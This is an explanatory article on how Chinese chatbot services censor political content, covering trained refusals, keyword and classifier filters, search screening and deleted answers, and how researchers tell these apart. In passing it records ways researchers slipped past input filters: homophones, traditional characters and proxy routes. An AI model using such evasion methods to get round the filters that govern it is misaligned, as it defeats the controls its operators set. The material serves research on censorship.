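# Censorship layers around the model in Chinese chatbot services

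## The parts of a chatbot service and where each can censor

Chinese chatbot providers censor political and other prohibited content in two places. They train the large language model that writes the answers, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, to decline some questions and answer others along official lines. They also surround the model with software and staff that block questions, interrupt answers or retract them. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require providers to "uphold core socialist values" in what their services generate. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) cites 2024 counts of more than 600 million users in mainland China and 188 government-approved providers. The paper studies five services: Baidu's chatbot, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot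 AI's Kimi, and DeepSeek's chatbot of the same name.

### One question on its way through a service

When a user types "Who is the leader of China?" into one of these chatbots, the web page or phone app sends the question to the provider's servers and displays what comes back. Everything in between happens on machines that the provider runs, which makes the chatbot a hosted service. A business can build the chatbot into its own product by sending text to those servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. In its terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) treats its website, app and API as one service and claims the right, for all of it, to set up "risk filtering mechanisms" and databases of the features of illegal content. The terms do not specify whether the same filters run on all three.

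A filter on the server first checks the question against a keyword library, which is a list of words and phrases. If it finds a match, the service rejects the question before any search or answer begins, which is called an input block. Yu's early 2024 article, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, gives the names of Communist Party leaders, Taiwan and Tiananmen Square as examples of what triggers such a filter. When Ablove and colleagues put the question about China's leader to Kimi in March 2025, the service blocked it at this check if they wrote it in the simplified characters of mainland China. The question got past the check in traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

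Next the service decides whether to search the web. If it does, it turns the question into search queries; Baidu's chatbot reuses the user's own words, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao send slight variations. The results matter to a censor because they can include text that the provider didn't choose for training. Ablove and colleagues found Wikipedia and the New York Times among the common sources, although the Great Firewall, the state's filter on traffic to foreign websites, blocks both in mainland China. In a search-phase block, the service stops during the search or right after it, before sending any of the answer.

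The model then writes the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, computing each from the question, any search results and what it has written so far. This computation depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds to a given input. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then teach it to follow instructions, and finally reward it for answers that match their preferences about safety and content. The model learns to refuse requests in this last stage. Developers in any country may use this stage to teach a model not to explain how to build a bomb. Chinese developers, Yu writes, must also use it to bring answers into line with "core socialist values".

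Training can lead the model itself to refuse a question (a trained refusal) or to answer it in full but follow an official line (a trained slant). A slant is harder to notice. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one answer described a normal rotation of officials, while the other four stated that he had been dismissed and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. A slant can also arise without any decision by the developer. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for what a model picks up from text that the state has already censored, in which prohibited views are scarce.

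Chatbot services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, which is called streaming. In the traffic from Qwen, for example, an answer on the Opium Wars starts with one message containing "The Opium" and another containing "Wars were". Meanwhile, a filter checks the growing answer. If it finds something forbidden, the service stops, hides or replaces the text, which is called an output block. Qwen blocked the answer to the question about China's leader this way. The server had already sent a statement that Xi Jinping was the country's leader and president, but the user saw an error message warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

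A chatbot service can censor an answer on the user's screen. With Baidu's chatbot, the user's computer may receive a complete answer while the browser displays only part of it. In other cases, text that the user can already see is removed, which is called response deletion. When Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and proposed another subject.

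The service also keeps a record of the exchange, and at some companies staff read what users and chatbots have written. According to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek may collect a user's prompts, uploaded files and chat history. Under its terms, DeepSeek will also keep records of suspected illegal conduct and report it to the authorities. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm with its own model, described its review process in 2023. As summarised by Mind Matters (2023), in-house or contract censors check answers for "risky words" even when the filters flagged nothing, and the company updates its word list every ten minutes. A reviewer's decision about one conversation can therefore lead the service to block later users' prompts.

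All these controls outside the weights are external layers, and they stay with the provider when someone else runs the model. A company can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights as files that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and adjust. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that the training data and the full training code usually remain private. DeepSeek, which claims an "open-source approach" in its account of how it trains its models, releases weights in this way. Anyone who downloads them gets the trained refusals and slants without DeepSeek's filters, logs or reviewers. According to Batke and Edelson's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, a Chinese chatbot answers more freely on a foreign server than on a Chinese one because these filters are missing.

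### Filters before chatbots

Chinese internet companies built much of this machinery before they had language models. They did so because the state can hold a company responsible for illegal content on its platform even if the company didn't know the content was illegal. The state cannot publish a full list of what is illegal, because an entry for the 1989 massacre would draw attention to an event it wants people to forget. So companies usually compile their own keyword lists. Batke and Edelson think this suits the authorities, because an official list would excuse any platform that let through something the list had missed, whereas a company that is unsure what is banned has reason to censor more than it must. The authorities also carry out checks. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a system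 that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test their responses.

Some of the earliest filtering was manual. In 1996 the founder of one internet company told a reporter that she cut off discussions on her platform when they became too political. From the early 2000s, search engines, including Yahoo's, returned nothing for certain combinations of keywords. Chat programs had their own filters by the end of that decade. In 2011 Knockel and colleagues showed that TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, filtered keywords mostly in the program on the user's computer and allowed extensive surveillance of conversations. In 2016 Ruan and colleagues found that Tencent's messaging app WeChat reacted to single keywords and to combinations of them. In 2018 Knockel and colleagues found that WeChat filtered images on the company's servers.

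Censoring combinations of words allows finer distinctions than censoring single words. An employee who censored content at a major search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" was sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang", the north-western region where many Uyghurs live. Search engines also vary their response. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) compared censorship on eight search platforms, including Baidu and Microsoft's Bing. Batke and Edelson report that research from that year found that some combinations returned no results, which the researchers called "hard" censorship, while others returned results only from pre-approved sources, which they called "soft" censorship.

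### Why a chatbot is harder to filter

Ablove and colleagues consider these older methods a poor fit for chatbots, but found that providers still rely on them. A chatbot writes new text and may answer the same question differently for the next person, whereas a WeChat filter checks a finished message and a search engine points to existing pages. Yu traces the problem to the training data. Text from the internet includes passages that disparage the Communist Party, so a developer who uses more varied sources to improve a model also raises the risk that it will produce similar text. Ablove and colleagues argue that removing every such passage is effectively impossible at this scale and would not be enough anyway, because models also make things up.

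A harmless question can therefore lead to a forbidden answer. When Ablove and colleagues asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese, four of the five services blocked the question at the input. Fortune instead asked about the significance of a landmark, and the massacre came up only in DeepSeek's reply. Similarly, the question about China's leader doesn't contain the sensitive name, but any correct answer must. An input filter strict enough to catch such questions would also block many ordinary ones.

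The provider also has to answer quickly. Holding back every answer until a filter had examined all of it would keep forbidden text from leaking out, but it would make every user wait. If the provider streams the answer instead, it sends the beginnings of sentences before the filter has seen how they end. In traffic from March 2025, the user's computer had on average received most of an answer by the time DeepSeek or Qwen blocked it.

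Training the model to refuse does not remove the need for an output filter, because trained refusals are inconsistent. Questions that drew any refusals were refused, on average, in only three of five attempts. DeepSeek's model, for example, refused to say what happened in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, in some runs but not in others. This makes training a weak safeguard for a company that must answer for everything its service produces. Early Chinese chatbots had little room for error. Global Voices (2023), which attributed the technology's uncertain prospects in China to the censorship system, cited ChatYuan, a chatbot that lasted six days after its launch in February 2023.

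### Filters around models elsewhere

Providers outside China put filters around their models too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, says in its safety appendix that services built on models "typically implement an external risk control system". It treats the test scores of American models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o as the joint result of model and filter. This is a competitor's account, and one part of it is an acknowledged guess. OpenAI's o1 declined about half of the test questions, which the paper says was "presumably" because of strict filtering around the model.

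According to the appendix, DeepSeek's own system compares the user's query with a keyword list after each round of conversation. If the query matches, the system sends the exchange and eleven written safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses that model's assessment to decide whether to retract the conversation. Most of the standards cover violence, self-harm, private data, hacking and bad medical advice, and would suit a provider in any country. A few lines reflect the Chinese setting, including a requirement to comply with local policies and laws and a ban on teaching users to get around network restrictions.

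Batke and Edelson distinguish censorship from content moderation, which a company carries out under its own rules. By their definition, a removal is censorship only if a government asks for it, formally or informally, and the company faces real consequences for not complying. American platforms also remove material because the law requires it, but the American list of illegal content consists mostly of child sexual abuse material, while the Chinese list is far longer and often vague enough for officials to apply it to almost anything. The same filter can enforce both a company's own rules and a government's, so the presence of a filter around a chatbot is weak evidence of censorship. Chinese services differ in that the law requires their filters to catch political content.

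## Telling a trained refusal from an external block

When a Chinese chatbot apologises and declines to answer, the user cannot tell from the apology whether the model wrote it or a filter inserted it. In principle, someone could find out by running a copy of the model's weights on another machine, without the provider's filters, search engine or instructions. If the model still refused, the refusal would be part of the weights; otherwise, some other part of the service was responsible.

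Running a copy of the model outside the provider's service can distinguish a trained refusal from an external block. Rewarding a model for declining questions about the 1989 massacre changes its weights, so the copy will refuse them too. A keyword library is a separate file on the provider's server, so its blocks don't affect the copy. The test also works for full answers. If the copy still follows an official line with no web pages to draw on, the slant was trained.

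The test shows whether a behaviour is in the model's weights or outside them, but not whether anyone intended it, because the weights carry censorship bias from the training text as well as the effects of deliberate training. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined how 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries described political figures. They use the word "censorship" without implying intent, because they found intent so hard to establish.

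### Hard cases

A provider can put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and the user does not see. If the instructions are to avoid Chinese politics, the model writes the refusal itself. A copy of the weights run without that prompt would still answer, so the system prompt is an external layer even though it works through the model. It is also one of the hardest layers to detect from outside, because the refusal looks like a trained one.

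Providers can also filter search results before the model reads them. The model may summarise its sources faithfully and still give a one-sided answer, with no refusal or error for the user to notice. This control is external too, because the copied weights would produce a different answer from the full results. A provider can get a similar effect by choosing where to search. Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbots of Baidu and ByteDance favoured pages from their owners' platforms.

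A model sometimes refuses because of a document it has retrieved, so a fair test has to give the copied weights the same document. If the copy refuses with the document but answers without it, the document triggered a refusal that comes from training.

A retrieved document can also set off an external block. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models questions about companies' annual reports and attached five excerpts from the relevant report to each question. For five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company, DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions were about topics such as revenue growth and business segments, but the company's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. All three DeepSeek models failed on the same five questions, which is consistent with a shared filter.

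An external block is most misleading when the server inserts a prepared refusal in the model's voice. When Doubao blocks a question, its server sends "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as if it were an ordinary reply, although a pop-up also suggests changing the subject. DeepSeek's website gives no such hint when it blocks a question at the input, so Ablove and colleagues had to inspect the network traffic to distinguish that block from a trained refusal. By the copy-the-weights test, both refusals are external, whatever the model would have written in their place. The model might have refused as well, in which case the external block hides the trained refusal.

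### Signs of an external block

Outsiders often cannot run the test because the company has not released the model's weights, as is the case with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. They have to look for signs in the answer and the network traffic instead.

An error code is strong evidence of an external block, because the model only writes text and the software around it sets the server's status code. When Qwen's service blocks a question, it returns HTTP status 400 (bad request) with a label indicating that the data failed inspection at the input stage. DeepSeek and Kimi send messages that mention a content filter, but with status 200 (success), because they need an open connection to stream anything. A researcher who checked only the status would count those blocks as normal answers.

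An ordinary error can also be mistaken for an external block, since a server can return status 400 for a badly written request. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, attributes 400 errors from Qwen3-Max to filtering on the server. That reading is plausible because the errors came on sensitive prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports only that several Qwen models returned too many errors through their APIs to be usable, which could be due to filtering or an ordinary fault. Even a clear filter error doesn't show what the model would have written, because the question may never have reached it.

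Text that appears and then vanishes is even better evidence of an external block. A model can stop partway and apologise, but it cannot delete words that the server has already sent. Vanishing text therefore proves that the model had begun to answer and that something else removed the answer, but not whether a keyword, a classification model or a person triggered the removal. Some output blocks leave the partial answer on screen. Doubao sometimes writes most of an answer, stops abruptly and ends with its stock refusal, which looks like the model's own decision.

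The way a refusal arrives can also help tell the two apart. Baidu's chatbot streams normal answers in pieces, but after some searches its server sent whole refusals in single messages, which Ablove and colleagues classed as blocks. This difference is informative only when a service normally streams its answers, because many programs request each answer whole. A server could also send a prepared refusal in pieces, so a streamed refusal may still be a block.

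Spörer compared two routes to the same model. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When Spörer sent identical requests through a proxy, a company that passes requests on to the provider, the model answered all 20. The weights therefore did not cause the refusals. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, and four concerned a state-owned bank. Two were about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The other six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter apparently made a mistake.

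Spörer concludes that researchers should attribute refusals to a model and an access route together. A model that never refuses through a proxy may still be filtered on its maker's own API. This applies to three of the eight Chinese models in the test, which refused nothing but which Spörer reached only through proxies. Proxies do not reliably remove filters either. Spörer got no refusals from Qwen3-Max through the proxy OpenRouter, but the 400 errors in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* came from the same model through the same proxy. The questions may explain the difference, since they concerned Taiwan in one study and company accounts in the other.

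The closest approximation to a direct test is running the published weights locally and comparing the answers with the hosted service's. In early 2024 Yu reported that models from Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan gave different answers on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, than on their platforms for Chinese users. Such a difference points to an external layer only if both copies are the same version and use the same system prompt, settings and search results. If the local copy refuses too, training is enough to explain the refusal, but the hosted service may also filter the question.

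A local test of one model is also a poor guide to another, even one from the same company. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from its weights on a set of adversarial prompts and found censorship in 74 percent of cases. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, another model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 10,030 prompts on subjects that DeepSeek-R1 censors, and it clearly refused only 13. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks. Still, neither result justifies a guess about what censorship is trained into the weights behind Alibaba's hosted chatbot.

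### Repeated wording and repeated attempts

Researchers disagree about whether identical wording shows that a refusal came from outside the model. Noels and colleagues call a refusal "canned" if its exact text recurs a set number of times across their prompts. They assume that an external rule produced the canned refusals, and they attribute refusals with more varied wording to training. Ablove and colleagues, in an appendix to their study of live services, attribute 57 refusals to the models, although these came in just five wordings. DeepSeek gave the same two-sentence refusal 36 times, describing itself as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Doubao gave 11 refusals in two wordings, Kimi gave eight and Qwen gave two.

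The traffic supports Ablove and colleagues' attribution of these refusals to training. Each refusal arrived as a complete, normally generated answer, without the signals that the same services sent when they blocked something. The identical wording is weak evidence either way, because a server can send a prepared sentence, but a developer can also reward one stock sentence until the model reproduces it exactly. The attribution is probable but not certain, since a server that sent a prepared sentence in the normal format would leave the same traffic.

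The refusals were also inconsistent. Questions that drew any refusals were refused in about three in five attempts. Doubao sometimes declined to explain why "Are you speaking for the Party or for the people?" had become a popular phrase online. Kimi and Qwen sometimes declined, in Chinese, to explain how to get around the Great Firewall. A keyword list gives the same result for the same question every time, but a model usually chooses each token partly at random, so its response can vary.

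Five attempts are too few to tell a trained refusal from an external block with confidence. A model that refuses a question with probability 0.6 each time will refuse five times in a row in about 8 percent of cases (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). At a probability of 0.9, the figure is 59 percent. An unbroken run of refusals can therefore come from training as well as from an external block. Irregular refusals don't rule out a filter either, because an output filter reacts to text that changes from one attempt to the next. Of the 349 queries that triggered an output block at least once, only 29 did so in all five attempts.

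The 57 refusals are a small share of roughly 6,000 attempts (80 questions in three languages, put five times to each of five services). They are weak evidence of how often the models would refuse without the filters, because the filters had already stopped many of the most sensitive questions before the model could answer them. Ablove and colleagues, who were studying the filters, call these observations anecdotal.

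Slanted answers are harder than refusals to attribute to training or an external block. Qwen gave five answers about Qin Gang, the former foreign minister. One described a normal rotation, called him "Comrade", praised his contributions to diplomacy and denied that he had been dismissed. A company that relied on training alone would have published the other four answers, which contradict that one.

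Ablove and colleagues attribute the denial to training, and its stiff official language makes this plausible. But they tested Qwen with web search on, and the service completed a search for nearly every question it did not block at the input, so an official statement among the results could have produced the same wording. Ruling this out would require running the weights repeatedly with no search results, or with the same results each time.

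Tests of downloaded models avoid this problem and suggest that slants are common. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found slanted answers far more often than refusals across nine open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, answered all 16 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, although two of the answers were short scripts that resembled refusals. The other 14 scored at the top of the study's scale for slant, while answers to matching questions about Western countries scored as neutral. Counting only refusals would have made this model look almost uncensored.

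### Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and foreign models

How the models were accessed makes one of the larger comparisons in the field harder to interpret. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*), Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and four of the American models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. DeepSeek and GPT-4o represented 2025.

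Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, in Chinese with English translations. They drew the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the authorities had blocked individually. A typical question is "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". Thirty questions covered less sensitive subjects, such as the Charity Law or the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They planned to ask each model every question once, in random order, in each of 100 conversations, but could not complete that many with Ernie Bot.

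When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

These rates include refusals from any source. Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human judgments more than 90 percent of the time, but it cannot show where a refusal came from, because a trained refusal, a sentence inserted by a server and an honest admission of ignorance can all contain the same phrases.

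According to the article, the study relied on "API-level prompting". The article does not give the address each request went to, the exact version of each model or any filter settings. These details matter because a request to the maker's server passes through any filters the maker has put there, while a request to a copy on independent hardware does not. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were available both ways in 2023. Baidu had not released Ernie Bot's weights, so its answers must have come through Baidu's servers. The errors Spörer reported show that DeepSeek's own API can block a request before the user receives any answer.

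External filters could therefore have raised the Chinese refusal rates, but blocks that returned only an error, like the ones Spörer met, probably explain little of the gap. Pan and Xu counted a missing response as a refusal, but found that missing responses were rare. Most of the refusals were written replies, so the main remaining explanations are trained refusals and prepared text from a server.

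Pan and Xu checked whether something other than government rules could explain the gap. Switching from Chinese to English changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training data is not a sufficient explanation. The gap was also much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were weaker. Both results fit either a model trained to refuse or a filter that covers both languages equally well. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, predated the rules that took effect in August 2023, but Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins may also explain its openness.

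Wrong answers are somewhat easier to trace. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A filter that blocks or deletes text can't write a false biography, so a model almost certainly wrote this one. The model may have learned to avoid the truth, or it may have guessed because its censored training data contained too little about him. Pan and Xu classed about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they assessed. They acknowledge that both filtering and gaps in a model's knowledge can produce such answers.

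The API results may also understate the censorship that app users encounter. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot respond to certain prompts by proposing a new subject and then erasing the whole previous conversation from the chat history, which their refusal rates do not capture. The text of a refusal can also reveal little about its cause. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, and Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. A filter could have blocked a draft answer that contained Mao's name, or a model trained to be wary of the subject could have refused by itself.

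## Screening the question: keyword lists and classifiers

Before a question reaches the chatbot's model, the server can check it with a keyword library, a classification model or both. Providers don't publish their filters, so most of what outsiders know comes from test questions and studies of older services. Citizen Lab found over 60,000 censorship rules on the eight search platforms it studied. Online translation services are more like chatbots, because they also take text from a user and return new text. *Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024) found more than 10,000 rules in five translation services available in China.

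### Matching words

A keyword filter can begin by normalising the text, which means converting variants of a word to one standard form. It might change capitals to lower case, remove spaces and turn traditional characters into simplified ones. Without this step, the keyword list needs a separate entry for every variant. Tencent's translation service reacted to 15 ways of writing Xi Jinping's name, including "XIJINPING", "JinpingXi" and the nickname "xidada", according to Lantern, a site that summarises research on censorship. Tencent could have done this by normalising the text, listing all 15 forms or both.

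Chinese text is harder to normalise because many characters share a pronunciation. For a while, internet users replaced the word for "government" (zhèngfǔ) with characters that sound the same but mean "totally rotten". Batke and Edelson report that as late as 2015, posts disguised this way stayed online three times longer than similar posts without homophones. By 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones. A filter can do this by comparing pronunciations instead of characters, but it will also catch permitted words that sound like forbidden ones.

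The chatbot filters of early 2025 were easier to evade. Ablove and colleagues took the 41 questions that the services had blocked at the input and replaced sensitive words with homophones in Chinese or altered spellings in English. They eventually got all 41 past the filters.

After normalising the text, the filter checks it against its rules. Each rule is a set of one or more terms, and a text matches if it contains all of them, usually in any order. The phrase "Great Firewall" alone triggered Kimi's input filter, and the title of a satirical song about censorship, "The Song of the Grass Mud Horse", triggered DeepSeek's.

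Other rules apply only when certain terms appear together, as in the search-engine censor's example of "concentration camp" and "Xinjiang". The invented questions below show how a filter with only this rule would behave.

| Question | Terms found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In which concentration camp did Anne Frank die? | "concentration camp" | Pass |
| Which grapes grow in Xinjiang? | "Xinjiang" | Pass |
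| Are there concentration camps in Xinjiang? | Both | Block |
| Why does Beijing deny that there are concentration camps in Xinjiang? | Both | Block |
| I'm flying from Xinjiang to Poland. Can I visit a concentration camp memorial in a day? | Both | Block |
| Why are so many Uyghurs locked up? | Neither | Pass |

The rule blocks the question it was written for, but it also blocks questions from a tourist and from someone who may want to hear the government's side. It misses the last question, which raises the same subject in other words. A second rule matching "Uyghurs" and "locked up" would catch that question, but it would also wrongly block others, such as a question about Uyghurs who locked up their shops for the night.

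Exceptions can reduce the number of harmless questions blocked. Tencent's email service, QQMail, has used keyword rules that stop applying when the message also contains certain other words. An exception for "memorial" would let the tourist's question through, but it would also let through a question about whether Xinjiang's camps should have a memorial.

To find out which words had triggered the chatbots' input filters, Ablove and colleagues extracted names and other likely terms from each blocked question and sent each possible combination of those terms to the service on its own. Every blocked question contained at least one combination that triggered the filter without the rest of the sentence. A keyword filter would produce this result, but so might a classification model that reacts to "Tiananmen 1989" alone.

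When a post matches, social media platforms delete it or send it to a member of staff. A chatbot user is waiting for an answer, so the service usually rejects a matching question at once. In early 2024, Yu found that a match forced the user to start a new conversation. Tencent's translation service withheld the whole translation rather than just the offending sentence. Lantern reports that, of the five translation services, all but Alibaba's left out text without notifying the user.

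Even a keyword filter can give different results for the same text. Ruo and colleagues found that 4 to 5 percent of Tencent's rules worked only some of the time. They suggest that the company's servers held different versions of the rules, or that staff were changing them quickly.

### Scoring the whole text

A classification model learns from labelled examples which texts belong to which risk category, then scores each new text for every category. The provider chooses a threshold, and the service blocks texts that score above it. Because the score depends on the whole text rather than on matches with a list, the model can recognise a forbidden subject in wording that nobody thought to list.

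A classifier may also distinguish opposing views of the same subject. In August 2023 the authorities told Chinese platforms to remove all content about a band called Slap, including its lyrics, videos and merchandise, but allowed criticism of the band to remain. A keyword filter can find the band's name but can't tell praise from criticism. In a draft on screening training data, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the market regulator and the national standards body asked for at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 political and discrimination risks. Classification models had to cover those risks and 12 others, such as breaches of privacy and the disclosure of trade secrets.

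Alibaba Cloud, which sells these models, claims in *Text Moderation with LLMs* that large language models identify subtle violations more accurately than rules do. It also advertises a model that is better at identifying "ideological themes, political sentiment, and metaphors". However, *AI-tocracy*, an independent study of a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells, found a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human censors. The gap doesn't establish which of them was wrong, but it means a provider cannot assume that the model will make the same decisions as its staff.

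A large model also needs more computing power than a word search. *Text moderation enhanced plus*, an Alibaba Cloud developer manual, lists a limit of 50 requests a second per customer for moderation by a large language model and 100 for most other text checks. The manual does not explain the lower limit, but heavier computing is a likely reason. The large-model service accepts up to 2,000 characters of text instead of 600. The user also has to wait for the check to finish before the chatbot can start its answer.

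A provider can save computation by running the keyword filter first and sending only the matches to a larger model. DeepSeek's filter, which checks each query after a round of conversation, works this way. The larger model can correct the keyword filter's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the texts that the keywords missed.

The threshold matters because forbidden questions are probably a small share of the total. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions, of which 1,000 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the forbidden questions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block 950 forbidden questions and 9,990 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless questions but let more forbidden ones through.

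A classifier's mistakes are harder to trace and correct than a keyword library's. An employee who finds a bad keyword rule can delete it and know exactly which texts the change will affect. Correcting a classifier means retraining it or moving its threshold, and either can change decisions about unrelated texts. The company also cannot list everything the classifier will block. Some services return the words flagged as risky along with the score, which helps a reviewer but may not fully explain the decision.

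Outsiders have trouble even establishing that a service uses a classifier. Researchers found 9,414 rules in Youdao's translation service, including some that no person would have written. One consisted of the character for "snail" six times, three other characters and the letter D. Lantern treats such triggers as evidence that Youdao uses a machine-learning classifier alongside its keyword rules. A classifier can react to odd combinations that resemble something in its training data, and researchers who assume they are testing a keyword list will record each reaction as a rule.

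### Screening search results

If the chatbot searches the web, the server can run the same checks on the results before the model reads them. It can drop a page that matches, stop the exchange, or accept only pages from approved sites, as Chinese search engines do for some queries.

False positives become more likely as the amount of text grows. Two words in a short question are usually related, but in a long article they may be paragraphs apart and unrelated. The risk also rises with the number of pages, and Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question in the tests by Ablove and colleagues. If 1 percent of harmless pages matched a rule by accident, and the matches were independent, about 24 percent of harmless searches would return at least one matching page (1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24). A service that stopped the exchange at any match would be almost unusable at that rate, so dropping only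 the matching pages is more practical.

Three of the five chatbots, those of Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, sometimes stopped after searching but before answering. A filter on the search results could explain this timing, but so could a slow check of the original question. The chatbots did not stop unusually often at this point when the search returned links to sites blocked in mainland China, such as Wikipedia, so the filter was not simply rejecting foreign sites.

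### Moderation as a service

A company that launches a chatbot in China can buy filters instead of building its own. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI* that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship platforms to smaller companies. Their report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank set up by the Australian government, argues that China's censorship rules created this market by obliging every company to control its content. Security firms may supply such tools too. The Washington Times (2025) reported on more than 7,000 lines of leaked work logs and code from the Chinese firm TopSec. The American firm SentinelOne read them as signs that TopSec was "likely" helping to moderate content for censorship.

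Alibaba Cloud's documentation (2025) describes AI Guardrails, a commercial product with separate checks for the text that goes into a language model and the text that comes out. Both checks look for politically sensitive content, pornography, violence, abuse and "harmful values". The product also detects prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions through text hidden in its input.

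Alibaba's general text service has more than 60 risk labels in ten categories, with separate labels for political figures, prohibited political figures and political entities. Each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the customer sets which scores count as low, medium or high risk. Alibaba advises customers to act on high-risk text immediately, send medium-risk text to human reviewers and usually treat low-risk text as harmless.

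Customers can add their own keyword lists, and a match counts as high risk by default. The service combines these lists with classification, and the customer's keywords take priority. Customers can also switch individual labels on or off, and changes take effect in two to five minutes. On request, Alibaba will take context into account, using an ID that the customer assigns to each user. This could help with a question such as "How many people died there?", which looks harmless without the context that shows what "there" refers to.

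Language models usually have basic compliance checks built in, according to *Content moderation*, a guide to Alibaba Cloud's tool for building chatbot applications. Alibaba offers a moderation service to find further violations in inputs and outputs, and developers can also connect it to other models. Apache APISIX, an open-source program that passes requests between applications and models, has a plugin that sends users' questions to Alibaba for checking. For some types of request, the plugin returns a rejection in the format that the application expects from the model, so the user may see it as an ordinary reply.

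None of this reveals which filters Alibaba uses for its own Qwen chatbot, or which labels its customers leave switched on.

### The dataset leaked in 2025

A dataset that became public in March 2025 was apparently built to automate this kind of classification. A security researcher known as NetAskari found it in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reports that it held 133,000 pieces of content, the latest from December 2024. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 300 gigabytes.

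Each article came with instructions for a large language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. Most of the categories that journalists have described are ordinary subjects, such as culture and sports. Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). The instructions also covered political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders.

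The articles included a business owner's complaint about corrupt police and a description of villages where only children and old people remained. The word "Taiwan" appeared more than 15,000 times. One anecdote about how quickly power fades used the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A keyword filter would probably miss the anecdote's political meaning, and a rule against the idiom would catch many harmless texts.

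When China Media Project pasted the instructions and a news article into Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, the models returned a category in a machine-readable format. A general-purpose model can therefore do this sorting without special training, and a developer could use its labels to train a smaller, cheaper classification model. There is no evidence that anyone used this dataset to train one.

The builder of the dataset is also unknown. TechCrunch notes that all kinds of organisations store data on Baidu's servers, so the location doesn't implicate Baidu. China Media Project says it couldn't confirm Baidu as the source, but still concludes that the data "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating the work of human reviewers. The database's location is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

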